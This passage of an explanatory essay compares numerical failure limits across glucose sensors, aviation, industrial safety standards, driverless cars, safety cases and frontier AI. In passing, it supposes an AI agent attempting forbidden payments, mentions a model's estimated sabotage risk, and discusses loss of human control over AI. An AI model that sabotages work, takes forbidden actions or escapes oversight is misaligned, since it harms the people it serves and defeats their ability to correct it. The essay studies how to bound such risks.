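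Relying on a bell curve creates a further difficulty. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to results six standard deviations from the centre, too far out for a test of the curve's shape to check. A logistic distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but it puts about 2 in 100,000 results beyond that point, roughly 19,000 times as many. Levy and Perl cite as evidence of accuracy a comparison with exact calculations on a 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance network, where the method was less than 1% out. However, an error of 1% could be ten million times the braking limit of one in a billion.

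The method also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear conditions, the calculation leaves out those misses. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, unfair treatment of some groups, or inputs outside the agreed range. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can overlook a narrow set of dangerous inputs and so certify an unsafe system.

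When the scores don't follow a bell curve, as often happened when language models received text with typing errors, one proposed remedy is to redefine the range of variation. For example, the tester might replace words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. The calculation may then be valid, but the certificate won't cover the typing errors that users will still make.

The first stage doesn't depend on this testing method, because an authority could fix a limit and have the assessor count failures in ordinary use instead. The next section discusses what the limit should be.

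### Reading someone else's certificate

A buyer or regulator who receives a certificate can check it with the following questions.

1. **Who set the limit, and when?** A developer who sets it after seeing the results can always pass.
2. **Does any limit apply to severe failures alone?** If not, the certificate may say nothing about them, however many limits it lists.
3. **Is the reported figure an observed share or a confidence bound?** The G6 could have had 99.05% of its mid-range readings inside the 40% band and still failed, because the lower bound would have been below 99%.
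4. **How many separate people, devices or tasks did the assessor test?** Thousands of readings from one sensor are weak evidence about other sensors.
5. **What happened when the system gave no answer?** The G6's software shut off 36 of 374 sensors early because they were not working properly. This prevents bad readings, but the wearer is left without any until a new sensor is working.
6. **How many versions did the developer test?** If 20 versions are all slightly worse than the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.
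7. **Do the published figures agree with one another?** FDA's summary for the G7, in Innolitics' *K213919*, has two tables covering 18,379 mid-range readings. One puts 99.5% of them within 40% of the true level, which passes, and the other 99.0%, which would fail.
8. **Can an outsider check every requirement?** The G6's published tables group laboratory values from 161 to 200 together, so a reader cannot confirm that none of those paired with a low sensor reading was above 180.
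9. **What would end the certificate?** It should name the changes to software, factory or users that require a new test, and the number of severe failures in use that would suspend approval.

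## How rare severe failures must be

The glucose rule lets at most 1% of middle-range readings fall outside its widest band. Test data can show whether a sensor meets that limit, but the FDA had to decide that 1% was acceptable. Other regulators have made very different decisions, and some have declined to choose a number.

### The limits in force

Aviation has the best-known figure, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. FAA guidance traces it to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Checking the combined risk of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share:

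10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. Suppose 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours. One kind of failure exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening in that time, but a hundred such kinds would together cause about nine accidents. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because airplanes designed with them, and with the ban on catastrophic single failures, have been acceptably safe in service. People who borrow the figure for AI often change its meaning. Levy and Perl, for example, divide one in a billion among the causes of a braking failure, whereas the British divided one in ten million.

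A hidden failure in a backup can make losing both the main unit and the backup much more likely. Suppose a control unit and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the crew checks both every hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in 10 billion. If mechanics check the backup only every 1,000 hours, it will be out of action about 0.5% of the time on average, and the chance of losing both rises to about one in 20 million per hour. The FAA tightened its requirements for such hidden failures in a rule that took effect in September 2024, according to AIN's *FAA Updates Certification Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024).

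IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure rises. Engineers compare the risk without the system to the risk they will accept, and choose one of four safety integrity levels (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026). The highest, SIL 4, has two limits (chart by the instrument maker PR electronics). A function that has to act less than once a year must fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 occasions. A function that acts more often, or continuously, must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. The SIL 4 bands extend down to 1 in 100,000 occasions and one failure in a billion hours. At one demand a year the two limits are nearly equal, since 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1.1 in 100 million an hour.

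Confusing the probability of failure per demand with the frequency of failure over time can make a poor system look excellent. If the pressure in a plant rises dangerously once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails 1 time in 20,000, the plant has an explosion once in 200,000 years on average. A chatbot that gets 1,000 dangerous requests an hour and mishandles 1 in 20,000 fails every 20 hours on average.

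The SIL figures also leave out some causes of failure. Lundteigen notes that reliability calculations cannot always include systematic faults, such as a design mistake. Such faults are the main worry with learned software. According to IEC, the draft third edition of the standard clarifies how its scope covers AI, but limits the AI-related requirements to hazard analysis and refers to outside guidance for the rest. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

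Rules for automated driving mostly compare the system with a human driver. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver attends to something else. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, judged against a competent and careful driver. One model in the regulation gives that driver 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk, a further 0.75 seconds to start braking, and maximum braking of 0.774 g. The system should avoid any crash that the modelled driver would have avoided. This test covers particular situations and does not set an acceptable failure rate.

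The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lets manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but a note offers 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indication. At RAND's assumed speed of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the current US rate. A developer would need about 750 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet the EU figure. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall, but it gives no rate.

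The EU's AI Act is vaguer still. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and developers to declare that level in the instructions. These requirements do not yet apply, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Levy and Perl complain that neither the Act nor the Council of Europe's treaty on AI gives an acceptable failure rate.

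Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models define their own levels of risk and explain which they will accept. They are expected to define these levels by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk, but the code sets no maximum probability of harm. The published frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards, and none gives a maximum probability of catastrophe. In 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by one of its models as "very low, but not completely negligible".

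xAI's 2025 framework comes closer to a numerical rule. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular benchmark. Both are limits on test scores, and neither is low enough to limit a severe failure.

| Rule | What it limits | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation guidance for large airplanes | Each kind of catastrophic failure | About 1 in a billion flight hours |
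| IEC 61508, SIL 4, rare demands | Failure to act when needed | Below 1 in 10,000 demands |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4, frequent or continuous use | Dangerous failures | Below 1 in 100 million hours |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Deaths | 1 in 10 million hours, as an indication |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Crashes a careful driver would prevent | None |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Overall safety against careful drivers | None |
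| EU AI Act | "Appropriate" accuracy | None |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Risk levels that developers define | None |

### Accepting a system that beats the average driver

In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report, Kalra and Groves (2017) argued for accepting driverless cars early. They simulated US road deaths in hundreds of possible futures under policies that allowed the cars to be sold once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The 10% policy saved more lives than the others in nearly all the futures, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

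Delaying driverless cars lets preventable crash deaths continue, and it postpones the road experience that makes the cars safer. As an invented example of the first effect, suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and driverless cars would take over a quarter of the miles. If the cars were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save 1,000 lives a year, so waiting five years for better cars would lose 5,000 lives. The regulator could not identify those 5,000 people, but their deaths would count as much as deaths caused by driverless cars.

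The conclusion depends on what happens after an early failure. Suppose that cars 75% safer would be ready after five years under either policy, and would save 7,500 lives a year. If a scandal over the early cars led to a three-year ban on the better ones, 22,500 more people would die. Early sale would then save more lives overall only if the chance of such a ban were below about 22%. That threshold would be higher if early sale also made the cars improve faster.

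In the exchange that Chambers reproduces, Strigini also argues that the safer future is an assumption, and that early adoption puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of later ones. Regulators would have trouble applying the standard, too. By RAND's formula from the earlier section, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 22 billion miles to show that they are safer at all, and even then they would pass only half the time. A regulator who allowed early sale would have to rely mainly on other evidence.

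### Demanding more than the average

A lower death toll can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose that over some distance human drivers kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, while driverless cars kill 40 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. The driverless cars cause 30% fewer deaths overall, but they kill 50% more pedestrians, who don't benefit from the ride. The safety engineer Phil Koopman argues in his 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a car with a better average can still be unacceptable if it moves risk onto vulnerable people or drives in a way that would be negligent for a human driver.

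In a 1969 paper in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. Peng Liu and colleagues found in a 2019 survey that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. These answers suggest how the public might react if the cars were only slightly safer than the average human driver. They do not prove that the demand is wise, since the same respondents accept the risk from human drivers every day.

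Supporters of the average standard can reply that pedestrians never agreed to the risk from drunk drivers either. A regulator could meet Koopman's objection by requiring that no group of road users be worse off, but this would take more evidence. Pedestrians make up about 18% of US road deaths, so to show that they match the human rate, the cars would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death, compared with 272 million miles without any death.

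Koopman also objects to companies that excuse strange failures as rare. He argues that a severe hazard is a safety problem even if it happens to hurt nobody, because a larger fleet will meet it more often and luck "doesn't scale". He wants engineers to fix each hazard the first time they see it. He accepts that companies will miss some unusual situations, and asks whether they can catch enough of them for people to live with the remaining risk. Someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable under such a standard. The standard also gives early warning of a loss of trust, which the average rate cannot, as Cruise found when one crash helped to end its programme.

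### Limits that tighten with severity

Some regulators set failure limits that do not depend on how well people perform. In aviation, the limit is 1 per 100,000 flight hours for major failures, 1 per 10 million for hazardous ones and 1 per billion for catastrophic ones.

Dutch planners long used a similar scale for industrial accidents that kill members of the public. For accidents with N or more deaths, the guideline was

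frequency per year ≤ 10⁻³ / N².

Under one scale, an accident killing ten or more people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one killing a hundred or more at most once in 10 million. An accident ten times as deadly therefore has to be a hundred times as rare. Planners who accept this scale believe a disaster does more harm than its death count shows, for instance by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a whole neighbourhood. A critic would object that the scale gives less weight to people who die a few at a time.

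When the limit on how often a failure may occur depends on its severity, underrating the severity makes the limit too loose. Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing's safety assessment had rated unintended activation of that software in normal flight as major, partly because it expected pilots to respond quickly. Major failures are allowed to be 10,000 times as frequent as catastrophic ones. Congress later told the FAA to put more weight on how manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does so. An AI developer can also underrate a failure by assuming that a person will catch the error.

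Strict limits can also keep useful equipment out of service. For small airplanes, the federal regulation *Equipment, systems, and installations* requires failures to be rarer the more severe they are, but gives no numbers. The FAA's older guidance for the smallest single-engine airplanes puts the catastrophic limit at one in a million flight hours. It uses the Concorde method, but with a higher accident rate and only ten kinds of catastrophic failure per airplane. Applying the airliner limit to these airplanes' instruments could make the instruments too expensive for owners and so cause more crashes.

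### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

English law requires employers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even when they already meet a set limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system meets this duty, according to Ladkin (2008). Under the executive's 2001 guidance, the highest tolerable risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

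Suppose a warehouse robot would kill one person every ten years on average, and a second sensor would halve that risk. Over 20 years the sensor would prevent one death on average. If the regulator values a prevented death at £2 million and considers a cost grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the benefit, the operator has to fit the sensor if it costs less than £6 million. If the operator only had to keep the risk below a fixed limit, it would not have to fit the sensor once the robot met that limit.

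The duty suits systems that keep improving, because a safeguard that was too expensive last year may be cheap this year. However, the operator usually knows more about the safeguard's costs than the regulator does, and can overstate them. The result also depends on an estimate of how many deaths the safeguard would prevent, which nobody has for many AI failures.

The upper limits conflict with comparisons to human drivers. An American's chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 9,000 a year, slightly above the British limit for the public. Applied strictly, that limit would rule out a driverless car that was only as safe as the drivers it replaced, even though rejecting the car would save no lives.

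### Harm that cannot be undone

A regulator can average over road deaths, even though each is irreversible for the person who dies, because society survives each crash and can change the rules afterwards. Navaie is concerned with harms after which nobody could correct the mistake, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. He argues that for these harms the burden of proof falls on whoever claims a system is safe, and that reviewers should examine each claim as though it were false.

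Averages work badly for repeated risks of unrecoverable loss. A civilisation that takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying itself each year has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. The benefits of the good years cannot make up for its destruction, since there are no later years in which to enjoy them. A company that occasionally loses a tenth of its value can recover, so it can reasonably use an average.

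Navaie argues that evidence should become stronger as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. He does not ask for zero risk, which no finite set of tests could show. He treats aviation's one-in-a-billion figure as an analogy but rejects it as a target, because alignment research (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) has no accident record or agreed list of failures from which to calculate such a figure. His principle gives reviewers a reason to ask for more evidence but does not specify how much is enough.

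Refusing to certify a system can also do irreversible harm, if the system would have prevented deaths. The argument against averaging is therefore strongest when one option risks destroying everything the other would protect. Few certifiers face that choice, and most can take the more practical step of making harm reversible before asking how often it happens. A bank that holds an agent's payments for a day can cancel a wrong one, and a company with tested backups can restore a deleted database, but no similar measure can undo a leak of medical records.

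### Arguing a safety case

For failures too rare to measure, many engineers prefer a safety case, a written argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on the text of a regulation on automated driving that also calls for safety cases from manufacturers.

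Safety arguments often express a tiny failure probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose an AI agent attempts a forbidden payment on 1 task in 1,000, the approval system wrongly allows 1 attempt in 1,000, and the bank's staff overlook 1 bad payment in 100. If these failures are independent, a forbidden payment goes through on 1 task in 100 million. That rate is too low to test directly, but a few thousand trials of each part would give a rough bound on its failure rate.

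The method's weak point is its assumption that the checks fail independently. If 1% of the attempts use a stolen administrator password that gets past both later checks, the rate is at least 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the estimate that assumes independence. A good safety case would list such shared causes and show what the developer did about each. The method lets an assessor use evidence that a test count leaves out, such as an agent's lack of permission to delete anything.

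A developer can also write a convincing safety case for a dangerous system. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe, treated the work as paperwork, and missed the fire hazard they should have found.

Outside checking is the obvious protection, and AI research has little of it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed the remaining risk or uncertainty, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attack test of its main claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%, and Navaie did all the scoring himself. The study still gives a certifier reason to ask who tried to disprove a safety case and what they found.

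### Numerical thresholds for frontier AI

Some researchers want developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to state a maximum probability of catastrophe. The physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a highly capable AI. They called this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who recalled that the makers of the first atomic bomb would accept about a three-in-a-million chance of it setting fire to the atmosphere.

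Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish limits on risk from limits on capability. A risk threshold might allow a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a model helps someone kill more than 1,000 people. A capability threshold might forbid the release of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Risk thresholds address the harm directly and can be compared with limits in other industries, but capability thresholds are much easier to test. The paper recommends that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely on risk thresholds directly only once risk estimates improve.

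The success rate that a risk limit allows per attempt depends on the estimated number of attempts. Suppose 50 groups a year seek a model's help with such an attack. To keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000, each attempt could have at most a 2 in a million chance of succeeding because of the model. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 5 to 500, the allowed chance ranges from 20 in a million to 0.2 in a million. Benchmarks don't measure the number of groups or the chance of success at an attack that nobody has carried out.

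Narayanan and Kapoor, members of the Princeton team, argue in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers estimate risks from past events, and astronomers calculate the risk from asteroids with a well-tested theory. There are no past extinctions by AI to count and there is no comparable theory of AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament with results published in 2023, the median expert on AI gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Under a 1% limit, the experts' median estimate would have led to refusal and the forecasters' to approval.

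The same doubts apply to capability thresholds, although less visibly. Someone who allows a model that passes one test but blocks a model that passes a harder one has judged that the risk becomes too high somewhere between the two. A written estimate of that risk, with its range, would let others see and dispute the judgement. But a precise limit could also encourage developers to adjust the estimate until it meets the limit, and outsiders could hardly prove them wrong. This objection applies much more to letting a single probability decide approval than to using a range to compare safeguards.

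### Weapon and operator together

Comparing a system with a person can also mislead when a person still uses the system. Critics say autonomous weapons will mistake civilians, or soldiers who can no longer fight, for targets. Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, replies that reliability depends on the task and the user as well as the weapon. He would compare people using conventional weapons with people using autonomous ones, rather than a person with a machine.

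Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target in 4% of engagements. An operator with time and a clear picture stops three-quarters of these mistakes, which leaves an error rate of 1%. A rushed operator who trusts the machine stops a tenth, which leaves 3.6%. If soldiers with ordinary artillery hit the wrong target 2% of the time, the weapon halves the error rate with the first operator and nearly doubles it with the second. Certification based on the weapon alone could not show this difference.

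Wood's approach also shows that the phrase "a human in the loop" can mislead, because the human's contribution depends on training, workload and time. But the approach does not settle how many mistakes are acceptable. If the weapon halves the rate of wrongful strikes and commanders use it four times as often, the number of wrongful strikes doubles. A commander who compares only rates would see an improvement that people living near the fighting would not. Some critics also believe that no comparison of error rates can justify leaving a decision to kill to a machine.

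### What the positions disagree about

Part of the disagreement comes from different views of who may impose a risk on whom. Kalra and Groves count each death equally, while Koopman also asks whether the victim shared in the benefit. They could agree on every crash forecast and still disagree about whether to allow a car that kills fewer passengers but more pedestrians. More test miles can show whether a car has this effect, but they cannot resolve the disagreement.

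A mistaken early approval does less harm if it can be reversed. If a regulator can withdraw a driverless car after 20 crashes, accepting it on modest evidence may be a reasonable experiment. That argument fails for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) the developer has published, because nobody can recall every copy. An assessor can often check whether mistakes with a particular product can be corrected after release, though supporters of early release sometimes assume they can and opponents sometimes assume they can't.

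Whether a numerical limit on failures can be checked against data depends on how much a system is used. A limit on deaths is becoming practical to check for Waymo's fleet, and popular chatbots are already used enough to check a one-in-a-million limit. But before approval, there will never be enough failures to count for a new airliner or for an AI-assisted attack that would happen once in a thousand years. Regulators can still set a limit in those cases, as they do in aviation, but they have to judge mostly from the design whether a system meets it.
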